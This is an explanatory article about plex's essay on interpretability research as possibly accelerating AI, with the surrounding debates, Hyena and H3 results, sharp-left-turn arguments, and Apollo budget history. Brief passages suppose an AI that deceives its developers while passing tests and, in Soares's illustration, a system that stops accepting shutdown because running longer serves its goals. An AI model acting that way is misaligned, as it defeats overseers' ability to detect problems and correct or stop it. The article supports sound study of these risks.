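# Plex's "A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy" and the dispute over whether interpretability research speeds up AI

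## The concern before the post, 2022–2023

"A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy" is a short essay by the user plex, published on the internet forum LessWrong on 21 October 2024. It compares researchers who study the insides of AI systems with the engineers of the Apollo programme, who may have advanced missile technology while believing that they served science. In plex's view, commercial incentives draw people who worry about AI safety into work that AI companies can use to build stronger models. Safety researchers had already debated this concern in 2023, after two machine-learning papers presented more efficient language models whose designs drew on findings about the insides of earlier ones.

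### What interpretability is for

A neural network is a large set of numbers that a computer adjusts, example by example, until the network's outputs fit its training data. Nobody writes the rules that the trained network follows, and nobody can discover them just by reading the numbers. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained network. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the specific internal parts and computations behind a model's behaviour. For example, it might look for the components that let a language model repeat a name from three paragraphs earlier.

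Interpretability has an obvious use in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. A model that had learned to deceive its developers could behave well throughout testing. Researchers might detect the deception by reading the model's internal computations, even if its behaviour never revealed it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave this rationale in 2025, writing that dealing with deception and power-seeking would require a much clearer view inside models than anyone then had. People in the field call this a theory of change, meaning an account of the steps by which a piece of work is supposed to lead to a good outcome.

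The same knowledge could also help someone who just wants a stronger model. Researchers use "capabilities" to mean both what an AI system can do and the research that increases it. When safety research unintentionally makes AI systems more powerful, they call the effect a capabilities externality. They call findings dual-use if they can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes.

In April 2023, the alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan described three ways interpretability research might speed up AI. Trying to make a network easier to interpret might also make it more capable, though they knew of no case of this. A finding might give someone else the idea for a better design. Interpretability tools might also speed up ordinary development, because an engineer who wants a model to learn some concept could check directly whether the model has learned it and change the training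 sooner.

How often interpretability research has sped up AI depends on what counts as interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on Stanford University's website, credits sustained study of attention (a component of language models, explained below) with many fundamental improvements. It counts ad hoc analysis as interpretability, including analysis that relies on intuition and trial runs. Under such a broad definition, the externality is large and unsurprising. The people arguing in 2023 mostly meant mechanistic interpretability, and there were very few examples of this happening there.

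### Two test tasks and a cheaper layer

The first example they discussed at length was *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, a December 2022 paper mainly from Stanford. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for a substitute for attention that needed less computation. Attention is the central component of the transformer, the design behind most large language models. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Attention compares each token with the tokens before it and copies information forward from those that match. For a text of N tokens, the standard method fills a table of N × N comparisons, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much computation.

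Their starting point was the state space model, which carries a running summary of the text instead of comparing everything with everything. With each new token u, the model updates its summary x and computes an output y:

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. To produce the next token, the model needs only the current summary, however long the text is. This makes state space models efficient, but they performed much worse than transformers on language, and Fu and colleagues wanted to know what they lacked.

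For a diagnosis they turned to interpretability. Earlier in 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had published a study of induction heads. An induction head is a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and predicts that what followed it will follow again. If a story has mentioned "Captain Ferreira" and the word "Captain" comes up a second time, an induction head raises the odds of "Ferreira". Olsson and colleagues argued that this simple trick accounts for most of in-context learning, a transformer's ability to pick up a pattern from the text in front of it without further training. The heads also arrive at a recognisable moment. As Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, recounted, a model early in training cannot copy a random series of tokens; later it can, and the change coincides with the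 appearance of induction heads. (The essay's own point was that plain behavioural testing had revealed the jump and that interpretability only explained it afterwards.)

Fu and colleagues used two small artificial tasks. The one they named after induction heads gives the model a string of the form

`a b c d e ⊢ f g h i … z ⊢`

and the right answer is `f`, the token that came after the marker ⊢ the first time. Associative recall is a test in which a model receives pairs of symbols and must return the partner of one of them. Given

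`a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a`

the right answer is `2`. They tried both tasks on two-layer versions of attention, of two existing state space designs called S4D and Gated State Spaces, and of H3, their own new layer. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Two-layer model | Induction head | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
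| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |

On the induction task Gated State Spaces barely beat guessing. Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs could not reliably do two things: remember the token that came after a particular event, and compare tokens across the sequence. They built H3 to do both. Like attention, the layer first computes three different projections of the input, Q, K and V, and then combines them as

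Q ⊙ SSM_diag( SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V )

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry and each SSM is a state space model. Take the pair "a 2" from the string above. The shift model holds the most recent tokens, so when `2` comes in, the layer still has `a` at hand. The inner multiplication acts as a gate that lets `2` through because the token before it was `a`. The diagonal model then holds `2` for the rest of the sequence, and the outer multiplication releases it only when `a` turns up again.

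The compute H3 needs grows roughly as N log N, where N is the input length in tokens. Making the input eight times longer, from 1,024 tokens to 8,192, multiplies compute by 64 if it grows as N² and by a little over 10 if it grows as N log N.

The layer also worked on real text. Fu and colleagues trained 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers) on 50 billion tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They measured perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token. The transformer scored 20.6, H3 21.0, Gated State Spaces 24.0 and S4D 24.9. A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest beat the transformer with 19.6.

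The hybrid's win is weaker evidence of interpretability's contribution than it looks, because Gated State Spaces with two attention layers scored 19.8, almost as well, without H3's special design. The three-point gap between pure H3 and pure Gated State Spaces better measures how much the diagnosis helped, though other ideas contributed there too. H3's multiplications came from an older technique called linear attention, and much of its training speed came from a new way of running the computation on graphics chips. Fu and colleagues also cited a separate source for associative recall, although they drew on the Anthropic study for a sketch of how a two-layer attention model solves it. Interpretability work therefore did influence H3, and they acknowledged it, but it is much harder to say whether the contribution was counterfactual, meaning that the advance would not have come, or would have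 come later, without that work.

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), a team that overlapped with the first, followed in February 2023 with *Hyena Hierarchy*. They wanted to match transformers without keeping any attention layers. Their Hyena layer repeats a step that blends each token with all the earlier ones, using a filter as long as the text, and then multiplies the result by a projection of the input. Gated State Spaces corresponds to one round of this step and H3 to two, while Hyena allows any number and learns the filters in a more flexible form. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity on the Pile, a standard text collection, with 20% less training computation.

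Interpretability's influence on Hyena is easier to see. Poli and colleagues guided their design with recall and induction tasks that they described as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", and they made harder versions, for example with larger vocabularies. They cited the Anthropic study among the evidence that attention uses only a small part of its quadratic capacity on language, which suggested that a method needing less computation might be enough. In their acknowledgements, they said the work would have been impossible without, among other things, research on the mechanistic understanding of transformers. This influence helps explain why plex later chose Hyena as evidence.

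### The 2023 argument over publishing

H3 alarmed some safety researchers on Twitter, and Chan recalls that this started the conversation with Hobbhahn about whether interpretability researchers should publish at all.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, had taken up the question at about the same time. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (Soares, 2023) repeatedly expressed support for interpretability. Soares guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, that it needed to grow, and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But Soares argued that a field successful enough to matter for humanity's prospects would find serious capability improvements by accident before it solved the safety problem, and would have to go private before that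 point. Soares proposed research closure, in which findings would be shared only within a trusted network of people across organisations who had committed not to use them to advance capabilities. Soares added that anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with the open capabilities research under way everywhere, long before turning to interpretability.

Because nobody can take back a published insight, the plan requires people to recognise the dangerous moment in advance, which is difficult. A commenter under the post made a different objection, that Soares treated interpretability as a hunt for a few big insights, which a small group could keep to itself. If the world instead needs good software for looking inside models, the commenter argued, secrecy does far more harm, because software improves when thousands of users complain and make small repairs. The commenter preferred a world with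 capabilities six months further along, in which everyone could inspect their models, to a slower one without the tools. The comment assumed that people who could inspect their models would use that ability to make them safer, and the trade is only good if they do.

Hobbhahn and Chan declined to give a general answer. They proposed selective publication, in which researchers would first circulate work with high capabilities potential among a few trusted people and organisations, and publish the rest widely. They considered foundational insights into how networks compute the riskiest, because these could change how people design or train models. Methods for detecting a particular property seemed less risky to them, and another example of a known kind of mechanism carried very little risk in their view. They also expected a handful of findings to do most of the good and most of the harm, so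 a researcher who had safely published several minor results could infer little about the risk of publishing a major one. Hobbhahn and Chan weighed these risks against the benefits of openness, such as letting newcomers join in and critics find mistakes.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thought publication rules mattered less than which projects people chose and what the field admired, because research that would do direct harm if published was mostly not worth doing. Nanda wanted a large field that prized understanding, and said it would be sad to see one in which status came from making models better. Such a field would have to include academics who were excited about capabilities. Nanda accepted this, arguing that "do no harm" was an unrealistically high standard and that trying to trace every indirect effect would paralyse people. Nanda thought that if interpretability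 ever produced real understanding, it would probably help both safety and capabilities, and that people should ask whether some lines of research helped capabilities much more.

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, was even less worried and considered it straightforwardly good to publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work. Ngo explained this view more fully in August 2023, in reply to an essay by Charbel-Raphaël. The essay had argued, among other things, that successful interpretability could prove useful for capabilities and that the world was too poorly coordinated for researchers to do it in public. Ngo answered that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it, and that interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of how these networks work. Ngo also rejected the general argument that people should hold back from useful work because it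 might encourage others to do bad things, but conceded that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability. Charbel-Raphaël later reviewed the essay and withdrew much of its argument about capabilities, judging that interpretability had not significantly boosted them so far, though a surprise was still possible.

Almost everyone in these exchanges agreed that the gains to date were small, but they disagreed about why. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher trained in physics, thought the gains were small because interpretability was still very bad. Bushnaq guessed that to detect deception properly, researchers would need to understand language models well enough to write one by hand, in ordinary code and without training, that performed about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Because people had found the current designs largely by guesswork, understanding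 models that well would probably reveal much better designs. Bushnaq therefore wanted confidentiality agreements and norms of secrecy in place before anyone needed them. Hobbhahn and Chan similarly thought it likely that the better a tool served alignment, the more it would serve capabilities too.

If that is right, an absence of capability gains from interpretability up to 2023 would be weak evidence about the future, and H3 and Hyena matter mainly because they show that interpretability findings could inform model design even while the field was weak. But the argument also implies that safety benefits and capability gains would arrive together, so it is not enough by itself to show that the capability gains would be larger.

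A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of H3 tried to supply that missing step. The commenter argued that any interpretability finding can be used for capabilities or alignment, but that far more people work on capabilities, and the problems there are easier. Findings would therefore be used mostly for capabilities, even if each one were worth as much to alignment. The commenter concluded that the field as a whole looked harmful and recommended narrower work, above all on the values of models, where findings would probably be used for safety. Another participant objected that the conclusion does not follow from capabilities problems being easier. One more way to improve a model may add almost nothing if many already exist, while a single workable way to align one could be worth a great deal if there are hardly any. This objection does not refute the point that more people work on capabilities,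 but that point concerns only who will use a finding, not how much it will help them.

Chan doubted that H3 should change anyone's view much in either direction. Researchers had credited interpretability for capability advances before, and as far as Chan knew, none of those advances had been used in the best models or kept working as models grew. Chan made this judgement in 2023, and later model designs do descend from this line of work. Chan also did not think the record justified publishing everything, because so few capability advances of any kind last that people can learn very little from each case, and a single one that did last could have a very large effect.

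## The post of October 2024 and how its argument works

plex (2024), in *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, made the case in three short numbered parts and put most of the support in six footnotes. plex works independently, and a profile page on the Effective Altruism Forum mentions "14+ AI Safety projects", which plex describes there as self-funded for quite a few years. One of them, Alignment Ecosystem Development, maintains AISafety.com, a directory of courses, events and jobs for newcomers, and AISafety.info, a collection of questions and answers with a chatbot. It also produced an online course in agent foundations, the mostly mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. plex therefore knows the routes by which people enter the field, and has a stake in the theoretical kind of alignment work that the post treats as neglected.

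### The argument in steps

The first two parts of the post follow the same pattern. A large effort surprises plex, a friend explains it by a use the participants don't mention, and plex wonders how enthusiastic the participants would be if they described their work in terms of that use. In the first part, the effort is the space race, which took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak. The friend's explanation is that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The second part applies the pattern to alignment research, and the third gives advice. The argument about AI can be written out as the following premises.

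1. Interpretability and "obedience" techniques increasingly dominate alignment research. plex gives no figures for this.
2. Partly opening the black box helps scaling labs, the companies that build the largest models. They can notice where a model's internals are inefficient and so find "unhobblings", changes that remove a limitation and let a model use ability it already had. They also get better tools for judging whether a change is an advance. plex supports this with one quotation, about Hyena.
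3. Companies therefore have reason to steer idealistic people towards safety work that is also useful to the companies. plex calls the reasons obvious and cites no hiring or funding decision.
4. A flattering story keeps researchers from noticing. They can think of themselves as saving the world, when they may be building tools that companies will turn into better products. plex only wonders about this in the main text, and adds a footnote on how people imitate each other.
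5. Interpretability and obedience techniques do not address the most dangerous part of the problem, which plex calls the sharp left turn. A footnote asserts this without arguing for it.

plex concludes that people who want to avert an AI catastrophe should form their own views away from commercial influence. They should then start from a theory of change in which their actions make the world more likely to survive, and reason back to what they should do now, instead of taking a job because it has "safety" in its title.

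plex claims only that companies' commercial incentives favour safety work that is "dual-use or even primarily capabilities enabling". Dual-use work could still do more good than harm, and *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* does not estimate the net effect. In a footnote, plex grants that some work in these fields might reduce the risk. On this view, researchers have to find out whether their own project is part of that work.

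Either of the premises about usefulness and incentives could also be true without the other. Interpretability could help companies even if nobody funded it for that reason, or companies could fund it in the hope of a commercial return that never arrives. Evidence that a finding improved a model would therefore not be enough to explain why the field is popular, and plex offers no separate evidence that incentives are the reason.

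### Obedience, Hyena and the citation test

"Obedience techniques" is plex's term for methods that make models do what users ask. In the best-known method, training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In a footnote, plex quotes Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who rejects the idea that such techniques slow the industry down. Critch says ChatGPT could not have reached 100 million users so quickly if it had not been helpful, and concludes: "Making AI serve humans right now is highly profit-aligned and accelerant." Critch limits the claim to the present because companies could make money without serving anybody once robots could sustain an economy with no human producers or consumers.

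Critch's ChatGPT example is the most convincing one in the post of safety work that speeds up AI, but it involves feedback training rather than interpretability. Feedback training directly changes the behaviour that customers pay for. An interpretability finding reaches customers only if someone works out how to improve a model with it, and people had been arguing since 2023 about whether that happens often. A reader could therefore accept Critch's account of ChatGPT and still doubt plex's claim about interpretability.

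Four months before the post, Critch (2024) argued in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that no research area, including technical alignment, is sure to help humanity. Researchers would like to find one so that they need not think about corporate ethics or geopolitics. Critch's argument supports plex's advice to think about how others will use one's work, but it applies equally to every other kind of alignment research, including the theoretical kind that plex prefers.

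For interpretability itself, the evidence is a sentence from the team behind Hyena, the more efficient language-model design from 2023. The team wrote that simple designs like theirs, shaped partly by "evaluation on mechanistic interpretability benchmarks", could become a foundation for efficient large models. This confirms an influence on the design, but the part about large models is a hope. Hyena's designers also built a new kind of layer, whereas plex describes looking inside a commercial model, finding waste and removing it. The example fits the broader claim that interpretability can contribute to capabilities better than it fits the particular route in plex's premise.

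plex also offers researchers a test: they should ask "Who will cite my work?" and not whether they can think of a story in which it does good. The advantage is that the question has an answer that wishful thinking cannot easily bend. Almost any project has some imaginable benefit, while a researcher can look up who cited similar papers.

The test is a rough measure of harm. Companies do not publish everything they do, so the most valuable commercial use of a finding might leave no citation. The test can also suggest harm where there was none, because a capabilities paper may cite an interpretability paper as background without having gained anything from it. Counting users also does not show how much each use is worth, an objection that a participant in the 2023 discussion of H3 had made to a similar argument.

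In the footnote on imitation, plex tries to explain how sincere people end up in the wrong work. Humans copy those who visibly do well, plex argues, and interpretability researchers have the signs of success: money, confidence that their work is useful, and a growing group of colleagues. The older alignment crowd, which expected the problem to take careful philosophy and mathematics and admitted that it did not know what it was doing, had much less of all three. plex also complains that many training programmes prepare people for well-paid, prestigious jobs as a poor substitute for reducing the risk.

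If this is true, a researcher should give less weight to the fact that many colleagues think interpretability is promising. The colleagues could still be right, since people can copy a correct belief, but it takes other evidence to show that they are. The advice to form an independent view is reasonable, but a researcher who follows it may still end up favouring interpretability.

### The sharp left turn

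plex thinks interpretability is unlikely to save the world, which would make its possible harm matter more. The reason plex gives is the "sharp left turn", a term from Nate Soares, whose proposal for research closure had figured in the 2023 debate. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares used it for the moment when an AI system's abilities begin to work in domains far beyond its training but its alignment does not carry over.

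The main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and it did so by giving them appetites for food and sex. When humans became clever enough to reason about reproduction directly, they did not adopt it as their goal, but kept the appetites and invented contraception. Soares expects something similar in AI because a system learns the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from many different tasks, so ability in one domain tends to bring ability in others, while nothing comparably strong pulls the system's goals towards the ones its developers intended.

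Soares illustrates the danger with an imaginary company that trains its systems in games and simulations. They are trained to let operators remove them from play, to avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft and to answer moral questions correctly. Everything goes well, and the staff decide that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes able to reshape the real world, and the training that made it accept shutdown stops working, because a system with goals can usually pursue them better if it keeps running.

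In plex's version, the "soft/fuzzy alignment techniques" that worked on weaker systems all fail at about the same time, once a system can reflect on itself and its guardrails. plex concedes one use for interpretability. It might help people control systems that are only slightly superhuman and only roughly aligned, and those systems could do research on aligning stronger ones. But plex thinks interpretability gets more effort than its promise justifies, and complains that nobody has plans for switching to the different style of research that would then be necessary.

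Soares holds the same theory of the danger but draws different advice from it. In a follow-up reviewing other people's research plans, Soares wrote that interpretability would solve the hard part only if the tools kept working on the difficult concepts of an AI that had already made the turn, the AI's design made it easy to aim at a chosen concept, and people understood it well enough to do the aiming. Soares doubted all three. Discussing a related proposal, Soares compared the difficulty to scanning the brains of mammals throughout evolution. Researchers might decode vision well enough, but once one species invented language and abstract mathematics, the old tools would no longer reveal what it was thinking about.

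Even so, Soares supported more work on interpretability, because better tools would help whatever plan eventually addressed the hard part. Soares also admitted to a "grim" suspicion that capabilities would benefit first, an early form of the 2023 case for research closure. Both writers think interpretability is insufficient and possibly hazardous, but Soares still wants more of it, so a person can believe in the sharp left turn without concluding that the field is too large.

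Not everyone in the field accepts the theory. A commenter under plex's post argued that humans owe their success mainly to culture, through their skill at imitating others and storing up knowledge, and that the gap in raw intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is smaller than the theory suggests. This objection weakens the case for a sudden jump in intelligence. It is less effective against Soares's worry about alignment, because Soares also thinks that much human ability comes from culture and textbooks, and he expects an AI to gain abilities in a comparable way, outside the training that was supposed to shape its goals.

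Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, later reviewed the whole dispute in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. He thought the comparison with human evolution was poor and proposed another, which gave reasons for both reassurance and concern. He also set out the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities, and attributed part of the disagreement to how much autonomy or supervision each side imagines an AI having. He ended up mostly pessimistic. In the footnote, plex calls the sharp left turn predictable and doesn't mention any of this uncertainty.

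### Apollo and the missiles

The figure of 4.4% is correct if "the space race" means NASA. In fiscal year 1966, the agency spent about $5.9 billion of the federal government's total of about $134.5 billion. This covers all of NASA, not just the Moon landings. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* attributes about three-fifths of NASA's spending from 1960 to 1973 to Apollo and related programmes.

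NASA's budget also leaves out military space work, which was funded separately. The US government's *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* lists the amounts Congress made available each year, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | NASA | Defense Department, space only |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 524 | 561 |
| 1961 | 964 | 814 |
| 1963 | 3,673 | 1,550 |
| 1965 | 5,250 | 1,574 |
| 1966 | 5,175 | 1,689 |

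In 1960 the military's space budget was slightly larger than NASA's. Over the next five years NASA's budget grew tenfold, while the military's nearly tripled. If the government had mainly wanted better weapons, it could have funded them more directly through the military, but most of the new money went to NASA.

Byrnes disclaimed expertise but raised a different objection in a comment under the post. Byrnes agreed that NASA's work and the missile programmes must have helped each other but doubted that missiles would have required most of what NASA did. Byrnes noted that less than half of Apollo's budget went to launch vehicles and a similar amount went to spacecraft, which are of little use for delivering nuclear weapons.

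NASA's budget records support this. In *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, Dreier (2019) used NASA's yearly budget submissions to Congress to estimate that Apollo cost $25.8 billion, within 1.6% of the total NASA reported in 1973. Launch vehicles took $9.4 billion, or 36%, and spacecraft $8.1 billion, or 31%. The rest paid for development and operations, ground facilities, salaries and overhead. Without the indirect costs, the launchers' share rises to 46%, still less than half. If anything, Dreier's figure for launchers is high, because it includes work on the Saturn rockets from before Apollo began.

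Byrnes also thought that NASA had usually adapted military rockets, rather than the military adapting NASA's. The early crewed flights fit that description. Alan Shepard flew in 1961 on a modified Redstone, an Army missile, and John Glenn reached orbit the next year on an Atlas, which the Air Force had built to carry nuclear warheads. The two-person Gemini capsules flew on Titan II missiles. Wernher von Braun's team designed the Redstone for the Army before developing the Saturn rockets for NASA, and the MIT laboratory that designed Apollo's guidance system had earlier worked on guidance for the Navy's Polaris missile.

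By the time Kennedy proposed the Moon landing in 1961, the United States already had Atlas missiles that could reach Soviet cities. The Saturn V that followed would have made a poor weapon because it was enormous and crews had to fill it with extremely cold liquid propellants shortly before launch. The Air Force was moving to solid-fuel missiles that could stand ready for years and launch within minutes. A lunar lander also has to brake with its own engine because the Moon has practically no air, while a warhead falls through the atmosphere to its target. The problem that missiles and Moon rockets share is measuring speed and position and steering accurately, and missile engineers had started working on it earlier.

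Some benefit did flow back, though Byrnes guessed that it was mostly indirect, through steadier work for contractors, economies of scale and shared overheads. For example, the Apollo and Minuteman II programs were both early, large buyers of integrated circuits, and each program's orders helped manufacturers make the chips cheaper and more reliable for the other.

Jackson Wagner, another commenter, answered Byrnes by pointing to satellites. In a reply also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of plex's post, Wagner listed successful military uses, including satellite navigation for guided bombs, photographs of enemy forces, and the detection of missile launches and nuclear explosions. Other hoped-for uses failed. The US Air Force never found a good use for soldiers in orbit, and the Soviet Union put a gun on a space station but could aim it only by turning the whole station. Wagner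 conceded that the human side of Apollo, such as spacesuits and life support, had turned out to be pretty useless to the military, but added that nobody could have been sure of this at the time.

Wagner is right that space technology mattered to the armed forces. But the examples are weaker evidence that NASA's civilian work added much military value, because the military and intelligence agencies themselves ran the main American programmes for spy satellites, missile warning and satellite navigation.

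plex then gave up part of the comparison. Most of NASA's work probably had no direct use in war, plex agreed, but the agency would hardly have received so much money if its work had not overlapped with a critical matter of national security. This is a claim about why the government paid, and it could hold even if few missiles benefited.

Another participant replied that the government had paid for prestige. It wanted to show that the American system was superior, so that neutral countries would side with the United States in the Cold War. Kennedy's request supports this reading. In April 1961, as The Planetary Society recounts, he asked for a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win", and asked whether the country could beat the Soviets in sending a man to the Moon and back. A government looking for better missiles would have had little reason to insist on sending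 a man.

The two explanations overlap somewhat, since landing people on the Moon also shows that a country builds good rockets. In a footnote, plex quotes Wikipedia on the space race, including both its origin in the missile race and the symbolism of the achievement. Still, the budgets and Kennedy's request suggest that prestige was the main reason for Apollo's size and military technology a smaller one.

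### The argument without the rockets

The history gives the least support to the premise about flattering stories. plex only wonders what Apollo's scientists told themselves and gives no testimony from them. Many had come to NASA from missile work, so they can hardly have overlooked the connection between the two. Some may have been glad to leave weapons behind, which would be nearly the opposite of what plex suspects happens to alignment researchers, who set out to do good and drift into serving somebody else's purpose.

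Even if the prestige explanation is right, Apollo still suggests that whoever pays for research may want something from it that the researchers do not, but this general lesson is too weak for plex's purpose. If Washington paid for Apollo to impress neutral countries, the parallel suspicion is that an AI company pays for interpretability to look responsible. Researchers there might then have reason to distrust their employer's enthusiasm, but their work would not be making AI more powerful.

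The premises about AI, that interpretability helps companies build stronger models and that companies fund it for that reason, do not depend on the history of Apollo. Neither does Critch's point about ChatGPT or the advice to ask who will really use a piece of research. Without the rocket analogy, though, the claim that commercial usefulness explains the popularity of interpretability rests on the Hyena quotation and on reasons that plex considered too obvious to spell out.

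## The replies from researchers, October 2024

Most of the discussion under plex's post was about its claim that interpretability is popular because companies can use it to build stronger models. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, thought that interpretability had not yet helped much with that, and that most of its popularity had other causes.

### Whether interpretability had improved models

Gao did not think anyone had yet used interpretability to make a major counterfactual contribution to capabilities. He also distrusted claims that a technique works when the main evidence is the paper that introduced it, and plex's only example, Hyena, came from such a paper. Gao admitted that he had not looked closely at Hyena and was going by his low opinion of papers that present a more efficient substitute for attention.

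Gao was not hostile to the field. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, cites his later work as a case for understanding a model's computation completely, even if that takes a lot of resources. His job also placed him well to notice if OpenAI had gained much from interpretability, though he said he could not go into details and could hardly know what other companies kept secret.

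plex asked how sure Gao was that he would have heard of training improvements with interpretability somewhere in their history, and whether he was counting Anthropic's work on steering. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, describe that work. Anthropic's researchers found where a medium-sized language model represented concepts such as deception and unsafe code, and changed the model's behaviour by turning these "features" up or down. Gao replied that steering a model this way was not obviously more useful than the other ways of steering it. If he was right, the work had produced a new method but not yet a counterfactual gain.

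Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, would have bet against Gao. He argued that Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, had shaped how a huge number of people think about deep learning, and that this had probably improved many decisions about capabilities. Habryka compared Olah's influence to that of *Linear Algebra Done Right*, a favourite textbook of many leading machine-learning researchers. He thought it would be hard to name anything concrete the book had done for the field, but he was confident it had helped. Gao was not convinced. He thought the most important intuitions came from elsewhere, and asked for an example of interpretability work that had changed how people thought about capabilities.

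If Habryka is right, interpretability does have a capabilities externality, but one that makes plex's explanation of its popularity less plausible. A profit-seeking company pays for research when it expects to benefit, and a better way of thinking about neural networks, once published, helps its competitors just as much. Gao said that work with large but diffuse benefits is often underfunded, and that people mostly do it as a labour of love. A company should therefore fund less of this work if it follows its incentives more strictly.

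Ben Pace, Habryka's colleague at Lightcone, answered that following incentives does not make a company short-sighted. He said incentives heavily shape Amazon and Facebook, yet their leaders do things that look wasteful but benefit the company years later. Gao thought such foresight rarely covers a whole company. A start-up can succeed through exceptional judgement about one or two things while everything else drifts back towards local incentives. Pace's reply also addresses only the delay. A company willing to wait five years still has little reason to fund a benefit its rivals will share, unless it keeps the findings to itself or expects its own engineers to learn more from having the researchers nearby.

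Gao conceded that interpretability would probably start to help capabilities as it improved. He was unsure whether it would ever help more than working on capabilities directly, because trying to understand the mechanism first had historically been less successful, though a good enough understanding might change that. Everything Gao said about the past is compatible with plex's warning about the future. However, plex's explanation of why the field had already become popular is harder to defend, unless companies were funding interpretability for gains they expected but had not yet seen.

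### How much of the field was interpretability

A month before the post, Delaney and colleagues published a count that helps check plex's claim that interpretability and obedience techniques increasingly dominate alignment research. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024 by research area. Work on human feedback, which is close to what plex calls obedience, made up 39% of the papers, and mechanistic interpretability made up 24%. No other area exceeded 13%.

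These figures support plex's impression of the companies, with some caveats. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues wondered whether this reflected that company's history and values more than general corporate incentives. The count also missed some papers. Arthur Conmy, of DeepMind's interpretability team, listed several in a comment under Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong post that shared the count. He added that the human-feedback category was broad enough to include almost any paper on the later stages of training that mentioned "aligning" something.

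Interpretability was more prominent among newcomers. MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors, supported 63 people in the winter of 2023–24. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Drew, Kidd and Vaughan, 2024) reports that 52% of the participants' final talks featured interpretability and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability. The organisers considered this too much and planned to shift places to other areas, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. MATS reports that it had deliberately reduced interpretability's share by the winter of 2025.

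In the latest staff count found, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025), McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, 122 of them at organisations he classed under interpretability. The 122 include all 40 people he counted at Anthropic but none of the 30 at DeepMind, which has its own interpretability team. His numbers are educated guesses based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 people work in just one branch of interpretability, which applies simple tools to practical safety problems.

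Two projects have since used language models to classify conference papers by their titles and abstracts. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) covers three large machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026 and identifies 2,328 safety papers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, including some on language processing and AI ethics.

| Source | What it counted | Interpretability's share |
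|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | Safety papers from three companies, 2022 to mid-2024 | 24% (mechanistic only) |
| Drew and colleagues | Talks by MATS participants, winter 2023–24 | 52% |
| McAleese | Technical safety staff, 2025 | about 20% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Safety papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | 28% |
| Silva and Oduro | Safety papers at ten conferences, 2025 only | 33% |

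Interpretability was clearly a large area, but the evidence on whether it was becoming more dominant is mixed. Silva and Oduro found that its share of safety papers fell from 56% in 2020 to 33% in 2025. In the three-conference dataset, by contrast, research on making models robust to hostile inputs was the largest area until interpretability overtook it in 2023. Both datasets contain only a few dozen safety papers from 2020, so the early shares are unreliable.

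The theoretical work that plex prefers is more clearly neglected. The active organisations that McAleese listed under agent foundations had eight staff between them, and the three-conference dataset has 27 papers on the subject in eight years. Conference counts probably understate this work, since much safety research appears only as preprints or blog posts, but the gap is very large.

### Rival explanations of its popularity

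Gao thought interpretability was popular because people can make progress in it. A researcher can choose a well-defined project and quickly find out whether an idea works, which he said was not true of most research that might help align a very powerful AI. For example, MATS applicants who wanted to work with DeepMind's Neel Nanda had to spend about ten hours trying to make progress on a small open problem in interpretability.

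He also thought that before a field produced impressive capability results, companies chose research fairly haphazardly, based on what appealed to research leaders and whether a good researcher happened to be free and interested. If anything, he suggested, interpretability's lack of usefulness for capabilities might have made companies less likely to pursue it.

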